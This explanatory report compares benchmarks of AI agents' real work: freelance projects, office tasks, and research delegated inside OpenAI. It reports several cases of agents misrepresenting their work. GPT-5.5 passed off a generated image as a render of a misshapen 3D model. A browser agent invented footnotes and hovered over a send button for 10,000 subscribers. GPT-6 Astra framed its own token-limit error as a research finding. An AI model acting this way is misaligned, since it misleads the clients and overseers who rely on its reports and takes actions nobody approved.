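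The gap between work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check closes only if agents improve faster on the hard-to-check work. Higher scores on judgement tests alone would not show this, because models are improving at almost everything. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations have risen from "clearly below the bar" to borderline in a year, but the scale is too coarse to compare that rise with a tenfold increase in time horizon.

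The most convincing sign of progress would be experts using agents' work. For example, METR could adopt an evaluation that a model designed, or maintainers could accept agents' fixes about as often as the fixes pass tests. In a shadow evaluation, the authors could recommend an agent's paper for acceptance, preferably after reading it alongside a human paper on the same question without knowing which was which. Several such papers in different fields would be much stronger evidence than one, since an agent may get lucky with a single question.

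The agents' behavior during a project would also be informative. A better research agent would abandon a failing approach on the third day and start again, or spend the rest of its budget on a larger dataset after a reviewer called the first one too small. Kirgis and colleagues could see in their logs that agents hardly ever did this kind of thing, so they could also see if agents started to.

On ARE-bench, the corresponding sign would be a smaller drop in score from the short checklist to the full one. But developers can train models on checklists like its 1,173 yes-or-no items, so a higher score could come from that training. New shadow evaluations are harder to prepare for because each uses a question with no published answer.

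## How much paid freelance work can agents complete?

Finished freelance jobs make good test material because each comes with a written brief, a price and a piece of work that a client accepted. Programs can't score much of this work, such as floor plans, logos and sound effects, so the Remote Labor Index has people compare agents' results on 240 jobs with the professionals' work. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the jobs. In November 2026, Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, its newest model, listed a score of 41.3%.

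### Where the projects come from

OpenAI had already built a benchmark from freelance jobs, SWE-Lancer, which it released in February 2025. It has more than 1,400 software tasks from the marketplace Upwork, worth $1 million in total, and an agent's score is the total price of the tasks it completes. In about half of the tasks, the agent has to fix a bug or add a feature, and tests written by engineers then operate the finished program as a user would. In the other half, it has to pick the same freelancer's proposal that the original manager picked.

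SWE-Lancer measures success in money, but it covers only software, where agents are strongest. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to fields such as architecture, animation and music. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, or at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Scale AI says the team chose freelance work because it shows most clearly what agents can do on their own.

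The team recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought 550 samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from other sources, they had 240, covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Together, these projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500.

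The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork and earned an average of $23,364 there, or about $10 an hour. The human standard is therefore the work of an experienced freelancer rather than that of a top design studio.

The sample is unrepresentative of the freelance market. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, and they left out back-end software because graders couldn't easily inspect it in a browser. They also note that software makes up a larger share of the jobs on Upwork than the site's list of categories suggests. These differences probably make agents' scores lower than they would be on a random sample of Upwork jobs. But the team also excluded work that requires talking to the client, which might be harder for agents.

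### From a brief to a verdict

In one project, a client wants to redesign a bathroom and furnish the rest of the apartment. The client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and a sheet of extra measurements.

For the bathroom, the client wants three designs, each with at least three realistic views, a board showing the materials, and the 3D model. For the apartment, the client wants six furniture layouts. The designer must choose one as final and develop it into plans for the lighting, electrical equipment, floors and toilet. The original floor plan is metric, but the layouts must give dimensions in feet and inches.

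The agent receives the brief, the client's files and a list of file formats the graders can open. In October 2025, it was also instructed not to ask questions.

A grader then reads the brief, looks through the professional's work and compares the agent's work with it. The grader gives one of three marks:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does.
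3. The same as 2, and the agent's work is better overall.

Three graders mark each project independently, and the majority decides. If the professional's work has small flaws, the graders accept similar flaws in the agent's. They have about 20 minutes and can stop as soon as they find a disqualifying flaw. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

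The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports results from July 2026, shows three agents' work on a bathroom project. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A grader who looked only at the picture could easily have been fooled. Claude Fable 5 produced the best plans and model of the three, but according to the paper, a client still wouldn't have accepted them as finished work.

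In the original study, graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly every project failed. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The team's own checks are more informative. The team re-examined every pass to remove any that graders had given too generously. Two members also re-examined 50 random projects and found no work that graders had wrongly rejected. The true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%, which would mean about 14 more passes for an agent that had only six. An error that large is unlikely, though, because much of the early work had glaring faults.

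### The automation rate and three other measures

The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work scores a 2 or a 3. Work that falls just short counts the same as an empty folder, and every project has equal weight regardless of its price. Mazeika and colleagues add three measures that capture some of these differences.

The first is a relative ranking, calculated much like chess ratings and called Elo after them. Graders see two agents' work on the same project and decide which is closer to completing it, or which is better if both have completed it. The professionals' work has a fixed rating of 1,000. The odds that graders prefer the higher-rated agent's work are

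10^(difference in rating / 400) to 1

At launch, Manus, a commercial agent, had the highest rating at 509, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest at 411. The 98-point gap means that graders should prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. The ratings can therefore measure progress even among agents that fail almost every project.

Dollars earned, the measure SWE-Lancer had used, is the total price of the projects an agent completes. Manus earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the money available. That is half its automation rate, because the six projects it completed were cheaper than average. A few expensive projects strongly affect this measure, since the $22,500 project alone makes up about 16% of the money available.

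The last measure, which the team calls "autoflation", is the fall in the cost of the whole bundle of projects when a buyer always uses the cheapest method that works:

1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method for each project) / (total cost using professionals)

Suppose professionals charge $100, $200 and $700 for the three projects in a bundle, and an agent can complete only the second, for $10. The lowest total cost is then $100 + $10 + $700 = $810, which is 19% less than the $1,000 professionals would charge.

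This calculation leaves out the cost of the agent's failed attempts at the other two projects. A real client would have to pay for them and would need someone to work out which attempts had failed. The cost of attempts hardly mattered in 2025, when it averaged $2.34 each, but agents can now spend far more on each project.

### Why agents failed

Mazeika and colleagues categorized the faults that graders found in the first agents' work, using about 400 evaluations. One piece of work could have several faults.

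| Fault | Share of agents' work affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An eight-second video instead of eight minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from one view to the next |

Many of these faults are basic. Anyone who watched the eight-second video would have known something was wrong, but the agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a 3D model or playing a game. They succeeded mostly at audio editing, image generation, report writing and charts that required only code. For example, graders accepted a pair of Halloween advertisements that one agent made for a recipe business.

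### Scores since October 2025

The table converts each automation rate into a number of projects. The last column shows the 95% sampling error, or how much the result might have differed with another 240 projects of the same kind.

| Agent | Reported | Projects passed, out of 240 | Automation rate | Sampling error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | ±2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 10 | 4.2% | ±3 |
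| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 15 | 6.3% | ±3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 20 | 8.3% | ±3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026, later revised | 38 | 15.8% | ±5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 43 | 17.9% | ±5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 50 | 20.8% | ±5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 51 | 21.3% | ±5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 99 | 41.3% | ±6 |

Claude Fable 5 originally scored 16.1%, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464*. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the agent had attempted only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. It had passed 35 of the 218. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6% (35/240).

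新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reported that the Center for AI Safety said the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The gap could have been a serious problem if they had been the hardest ones. The Center has since revised the score to 15.8%, or 38 passes out of 240. If the first 35 passes stood, the agent passed three of the other 22 projects, about the same rate as before.

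Sampling error was a bigger source of uncertainty than the missing projects. For a pass rate *p* on *n* projects, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 35 passes out of 218, the 95% margin of error is 4.9 points either way, so the original result was compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 21%. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate. Small gaps on it could be sampling error, including Claude Opus 5.5's one-project lead over GPT-6 Astra in the November results. The rise from six projects to 99 is far too large to be sampling error.

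Models that score well on other benchmarks can still do poorly on freelance projects. Gemini 3 Pro passed only three projects, although it beat the human reference solutions on average in RE-Bench, a test of research engineering.

A score of 100% is also not the human level. The index has one professional attempt per project, and the team kept only projects where that attempt had succeeded. A second freelancer with the same brief would surely fail to match the first some of the time, though nobody knows how often.

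### The model or the test conditions?

Between October 2025 and July 2026, the Center for AI Safety changed the test conditions as well as the models.

| Condition | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5 |
| Time limit | One hour by default for agents using a desktop | 24 hours |
| Scaffold | Scale AI's own, an open-source one, or the agent's own product | Claude Code or Codex, with added control of the screen |
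| Software | A command line or desktop, with AI tools for media in some set-ups | A desktop with more than 30 professional programs |
| Review | Left to the agent | A second agent acting as a demanding client |

The second agent is probably the most important addition. It opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the second approves it or the budget is spent. The Center found that agents tend to overrate their own work and that this loop improved the results, but it does not say by how much.

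The list of faults from 2025 suggests that having a second agent check the work could help substantially. The second agent should easily notice an empty file or a missing video, though it can't supply design skills that the first agent lacks.

Scores already differed by scaffold at launch. GPT-5 passed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it used a desktop, though a difference that small could easily be luck.

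The July results don't include an older model running under the new conditions, so the increase from 10 projects for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.8 could come entirely from the better conditions. The increase from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is better evidence that the models improved, since both ran in Claude Code with a second agent reviewing their work. Fable 5's spending cap was three times as high, but the model also cost more per token, and the Center set both caps high enough that most projects would finish within them.

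A client doesn't need to separate the two effects, since anyone can add a second agent, but the cost does matter. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, its 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 that passed. Professionals charged $633 on average. The actual cost was presumably well below the cap, but at a 16% success rate, a client who can't tell in advance which projects an agent will complete may not save money. At a 41% success rate, spending $150 per project would come to about $360 per success.

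Anthropic's product page doesn't list the spending caps or the graders for the November scores, so they may not be fully comparable with the July ones. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, so the same cap would buy 25% more tokens, but that can't plausibly explain a jump from 43 projects to 99.

The model's improved visual skills are a more likely explanation. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing objects and reports that the model's score on a chart-reading test rose from 44.8% to 73.4%. Much of the work in the Remote Labor Index requires seeing and building things, so a model that had mainly improved at writing would have gained less.

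### Why AI judges can't replace people

Grading one agent takes up to 720 separate evaluations. Evaluations averaged 11.4 minutes each in 2025, so 720 would take nearly 140 hours. The team expects evaluations to take longer as the agents' faults become less obvious.

To save some of this effort, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. The judge opens and inspects the agent's work and the professional's in the relevant programs, then decides whether a client would accept the agent's. People had accepted 3.3% of the work of four earlier agents, and the Center adjusted the judge's pass mark until it accepted about the same share. The Center then tried the judge on two new agents.

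| Agent | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 15, so its pass counts don't reliably measure how much work an agent can do. It ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, so it could still help a developer decide which of two versions is better.

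The Center's explanation is that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. To discover that GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom was fake, a judge has to open the 3D model in a design program and look at it from several sides. Using such programs is still one of agents' weakest skills, so the judge tends to miss the same faults the agent missed.

The new review step may have made this worse. The July agents revised their work until another AI approved it, which should remove the faults an AI can detect but leave the rest. An AI judge that misses similar faults would then find little wrong with the work. The Center had set the judge's pass mark using earlier agents, which didn't have this kind of review.

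### Long projects are no harder than short ones

The Center also tried to apply METR's time-horizon method to the projects, but found that agents' success rates didn't fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. An agent that succeeds on about 16% of projects at every length has no 50% time horizon.

Whether agents can complete a job seems to depend much more on the type of work than on how long it takes a person. Agents couldn't transcribe a short piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, or playtest a game that runs in real time. But they took minutes to finish some digital art and programming jobs that would have taken a person hours. Length is more likely to predict difficulty in METR's suite because it consists mostly of software tasks, which require fairly similar skills.

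The evidence has some weaknesses. Freelancers reported their own times, often as round numbers and sometimes from memory of work done years earlier, and 16% of the projects have no reported time. Errors like these would hide a weak relationship between length and difficulty. The three agents also had only 73 successes between them in the July results. These problems probably couldn't hide a relationship as strong as the one METR found, but length may still matter within a single field, such as 3D modelling.

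This is a serious problem for using time horizons to forecast the arrival of a drop-in remote worker, because an agent that can handle month-long software projects might still fail at an afternoon's work in another field.

### What a freelance project leaves out of a job

Mazeika and colleagues prepared the projects in the Remote Labor Index so that the brief and files contain everything the agent needs. Real clients often leave something out, change their minds or ask for another version after seeing the first. A good freelancer asks what the client meant by "modern" before spending ten hours on a design, but the benchmark doesn't test whether agents ask such questions.

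The team also excluded open-ended contracts, work that requires colleagues, and anything that involves a client's live systems. It left out search-engine optimisation because the results take time to appear. These exclusions make the grading fair and practical, but they remove much of what employees do. Each project on the index starts from nothing and ends on delivery, whereas an employee has to remember last month's decisions, notice when a request conflicts with one from another manager, and deal with the consequences of earlier mistakes.

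Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at the kinds of remote work their benchmark leaves out. Such an agent would be an excellent contractor for well-specified projects, but an employer would still not know whether it could work with the same client for a year.

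## How do agents do on ordinary office work?

Much office work consists of producing reports, spreadsheets, slides and plans for an employer who already has standards and habits. Two tests of such work give opposite impressions of current AI. On GDPval, which OpenAI built from tasks written by experienced professionals, graders rated the work of the model with the best published score at least as good as the professional's about 85% of the time. But in October 2026, Epoch AI gave leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work and found that it would have rejected or revised every result.

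### GDPval compares models with professionals

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the work for *GDPval* by starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, counting an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks are done on a computer. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

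Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own completed work. Tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks.

The original results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. An expert in the occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the original study, every model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt. That required 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work at an hour each.

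The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

A model's score is the percentage of comparisons that it wins or ties. Because ties count in the model's favour, 50% is not the level at which a model equals a professional. If two equally good professionals tied on a share *t* of the tasks, each would win or tie

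(1 + *t*) / 2

of the comparisons. With ties on 20% of tasks, that is 60%. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, scored 47.6%, so it was probably further behind the professionals than its score suggests.

Models released by April 2026 did far better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Graders preferred the professional's work in 15.1% of the comparisons with GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more of the comparisons were ties.

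This leaves little room for later models to improve. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, doesn't list a GDPval score. The professional tests it does list include AutomationBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, since OpenAI could measure win rates against a strong model's work instead of the professionals'. That would still show which model is better, but the score would no longer compare models with people.

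In 2025, the most common reason graders gave for a loss by Claude, Gemini or Grok was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to supply a promised file. GPT-5 followed instructions best but had trouble with formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares.

A user could fix some of these problems with a better prompt. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and check the layout, the share of runs in which it inspected its own work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The share of its slide files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

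GDPval leaves out work that depends on conversations with other people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Each request contains all the context, and the model gets no feedback before it submits. GDPval therefore doesn't test finding out what someone wants, which can be a large part of an office job.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI began with a much more informal test. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho took three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one.

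One task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The agent's website worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's. Another task was to write a newsletter article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback totaling about 40 comments, the article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

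The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and its newsletter platform, which usually takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to the newsletter but left out some footnotes and invented the others. At one point it hovered the cursor over the button that would have sent the result to more than 10,000 subscribers. Epoch AI gave agents a 10% chance of managing this task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about mid-2028.

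The October test was larger and more systematic. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe six models attempting 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new hire, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. This setup comes close to the definition of a drop-in remote worker, at least for a first assignment.

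Each task has a rubric listing the requirements Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work. The score is the percentage of these requirements that the model meets, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. One task asks for a graphic in the organisation's style, which the model has to infer from many examples. Claude Fable 5.1 put so much into its chart that readers would have struggled to see the point, whereas one of Epoch AI's designers produced a clean, simple chart.

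Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. They warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. Models did best at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, and worse when they had to use judgement. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

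In a pilot experiment that tested other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Instead of raising the limit and running the experiment again, Astra presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. If one of those models would have answered 80% of the questions correctly, and the limit cut off 22% of its answers at random, its measured accuracy would fall to about 62%. A reader who didn't know about the limit would conclude that the model was much weaker than it was.

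Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. The agents in the shadow evaluations showed the same weakness.

Epoch AI removed one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step in its own work. The 65% average therefore excludes a task that AI can already do. If Epoch AI keeps removing such tasks, its average could stay below 100% for years even as agents take over more of the work.

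In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that now lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees. That same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Both claims could be true, since an output can be normal for an industry and still not be good enough for a particular employer to publish.

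Epoch AI's test may be too harsh. It covers a single small organisation, and the people who set the standard are judging whether a machine can do their own jobs, though they were willing to hand over the chart task once a model could do it. A model also gets only one attempt, while Ho usually gets plenty of comments from colleagues on a draft, but in February 40 comments weren't enough to fix the article. A more serious weakness is that the test has only 11 tasks, so a few that happen to suit one model could easily change the ranking.

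A model that met every requirement on all 11 tasks still might not replace anyone, because people would spend more time on whatever the model couldn't do. Ho gives the example of podcast interviews, for which Epoch AI's staff prepare questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the interviewer's main contribution would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Such work is hard to include in a benchmark because people may not notice that it matters until the rest of the job has become easy.

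### Tests with colleagues and company systems

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) tests agents in a simulated software company. Its 175 tasks include software engineering, project management and financial analysis. Agents have to browse the web, write code and talk to simulated co-workers, whereas the models in Epoch AI's test had no colleagues to consult.

*TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark based on the same simulation, describes the company's working copies of four programs. GitLab holds the code, Plane tracks projects, RocketChat carries messages and ownCloud stores files. Language models play the other employees. A task might require an agent to find an unfinished item in Plane, message the colleague responsible for it and save a report in ownCloud. A program then determines which checkpoints the agent has reached, so an agent that did everything except save the report would get partial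 credit.

Using language models as simulated colleagues makes it possible to test coordination cheaply and repeatedly, but they are probably easier to work with than real colleagues. They reply immediately, are always available and have no reason to protect their own budgets. The tasks are also well-scoped administrative and coding jobs. Even so, *TheAgentCompany* concluded that the agents of 2024 were not close to automating all of them.

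A newer simulation, ORGWorld, shows that agents have improved in the two years since that verdict. It tests whether an agent can get through a nine-hour workday in which its responsibilities change, while following the organisation's rules and without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Of the other 16 models, 13 completed less than 20%.

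Fable 5.2 completed 39 of the benchmark's 56 simulations, and Gemini completed 31. With a sample this small, each model's score has a sampling error of about 12 or 13 percentage points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead over Gemini could be luck. Both models' lead over the 13 weakest is too large to be luck. An employer who tried one of those 13 would reach a very different conclusion about office automation from one who tried Fable 5.2, even though both were using current AI. Even Fable 5.2, with a 70% success rate, fails to complete about three in ten simulated workdays.

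### Why the tests disagree

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that the model completed 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two tests differ in several ways.

| Test | What the agent receives | What it produces | What counts as success | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A full request and reference files | Documents, slides, spreadsheets and some media | Work at least as good as a professional's | Experts in the occupation, without labels | GPT-5.5: 84.9% |
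| Epoch AI's own work | A new hire's context, a workspace and a Google account | Graphics, reports, data tools and research plans | Every requirement in the rubric | Epoch AI, by its standard for staff | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 65% of requirements |
| TheAgentCompany | Four company systems and simulated colleagues | Code, administration and financial analysis | Checkpoints, with partial credit | A program | Agents of 2024 "not close" to doing every task |
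| Remote Labor Index | A complete brief and the client's files | Designs, 3D models, animation, audio and other projects | Work a client would accept, as good as the professional's | Human graders | GPT-5.5: 6.3% |

Task length explains little of the gap between agents' results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, since agents did no worse on the index's longer freelance projects. Careless grading probably doesn't explain the gap either, because GDPval's experts spend more than an hour on each comparison, far longer than the Remote Labor Index's graders took in 2025.

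Even the rules for success are similar. Both tests count a draw with the professional as a success, though the freelance index also requires work that a client would accept. A model could win on GDPval with work that no one would use if the professional's version was worse, but that can't happen often when the professionals are this experienced and several people have reviewed each task.

The difference in the kind of work is a better explanation. The Remote Labor Index excludes content writing and includes a lot of visual work in specialised programs. GDPval includes some video, audio and design files, but it selects occupations by their total wages, and highly paid digital work presumably involves far more text and spreadsheets than 3D models. GPT-5.5 can be better than a professional at work with text and spreadsheets while being nearly useless at 3D modelling.

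This doesn't explain Epoch AI's results, because the short reports and charts its tasks ask for are much like the documents in GDPval. The difference in context probably matters more. A GDPval request includes everything the model needs to know, whereas in Epoch AI's tasks the model has to find the relevant material and infer the house style from examples. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval's requests, the model they tested did worse.

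Epoch AI also grades work against a pass mark instead of asking graders which of two outputs they prefer. A grader comparing two reports can pick the better one even if it contains three mistakes, all of which someone would have to find and correct before an editor could publish it.

A strict pass mark can produce very low pass rates. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a benchmark of 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files in total. Agents must examine a client's records and find issues the client may have missed. An attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the rubric, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. Fable 5.1 passes 9.6% and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%, although both met about two-thirds of Epoch AI's requirements.

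Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits when a test reveals a weakness that more data might fix. Still, requiring a high score is reasonable for a tax return. An employer interpreting the 10.8% would want to know how often qualified accountants reach 95% on the same assignments. If they did so only a third of the time, the agents' result would look much better.

Who judges the work also affects which faults count. GDPval's experts consider style, layout and appearance as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original study partly because its documents and slides looked good, although GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. AA-Briefcase, another test of office tasks, rates presentation separately. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that Sol had the highest rating for presentation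 but trailed Fable 5 in the overall ranking.

Two human experts in the same occupation agreed 71% of the time when grading GDPval work, so many individual verdicts would change with a different grader. Averaging thousands of comparisons removes most of this noise from a model's score. But an employee's work usually goes to one manager, and an agent that pleases the average expert may still regularly annoy that manager.

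Practice on similar tasks may also have raised GDPval scores. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks, along with an automatic grader that agrees with human experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agree with each other. A developer can therefore train a model on similar requests and get quick feedback. Epoch AI's tasks are harder to prepare for because they depend on the habits of one small organisation.

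OpenAI could test how much the pass mark matters by asking managers in each occupation whether they would send the model outputs that won on GDPval to a client unchanged. If most managers said yes, the models Epoch AI tested probably failed because they had to find their own context or meet unusually demanding standards. If most said no, the professionals' versions might not pass either, and a high win rate would be weak evidence that a company could use the work without checking it.

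## Do benchmark scores match what happens in real AI research?

Benchmark scores can be compared with records of the work that AI companies' researchers give agents every day. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed about 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That seems low given that in June METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning a predicted 50% success rate on tasks that take a person that long. Yet in November METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

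### How OpenAI grades its agents

OpenAI's estimates come from logs of its staff's work with coding agents. For its first report, published on September 6, it sampled 2% of conversations from January through July and had an AI agent classify them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose over those months, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the last six months of data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

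OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on November 18 with an updated method. These figures cover only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a person | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not account for the whole increase. Success also depends heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

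If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Conversely, researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

Another reason for caution is that an AI graded the work. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed two to three times as much freelance work as human graders did. OpenAI's classifier is probably more accurate than that judge, because research code is usually easier to check than a bathroom design, but the researchers who requested the work can best judge its quality.

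### The evidence for a research intern

In its September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building a research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It didn't say what success rate would count as reaching the goal. It based this claim on several measurements that all moved in the same direction.

One measure is how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, the figures were $2,400 a day and 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. These figures measure inputs to the research, and some of the dollar increase may come from switching to more expensive models.

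The decline in requests for human help is better evidence. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. Researchers would presumably have kept asking colleagues if the agents' answers had been useless. But this shows only that agents are good at troubleshooting, which is a small part of an intern's job.

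The definition of an intern also includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The longest tasks in OpenAI's discussion of success rates take four to eight hours, and even in October agents completed only 35% of these on their own. Since the definition allows human direction, needing help doesn't disqualify an agent. It might be normal for a human intern to finish a third of day-long tasks alone, and more with some guidance. The claim is therefore reasonable for tasks of up to a day, but the success rates only weakly support it for longer ones.

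The reports also don't suggest that agents have taken over the direction of research. High-level planning made up very little of the text agents produced in the first eight months of the year. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, agents contributed noticeably more to the ideas behind the later model, though it is hard to know how much credit an agent deserves for an insight that came up while a researcher was working with it.

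### Naam's comparison with time horizons

Naam uses OpenAI's November data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He compares the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company with the 80% horizon expected from METR's chart.

For the second number, Naam relies on horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster can use models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon to estimate the horizon that corresponds to a given ECI score, then apply this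 to models METR hasn't measured.

For the models the companies' staff were using, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the frontier on September 1, the inferred 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

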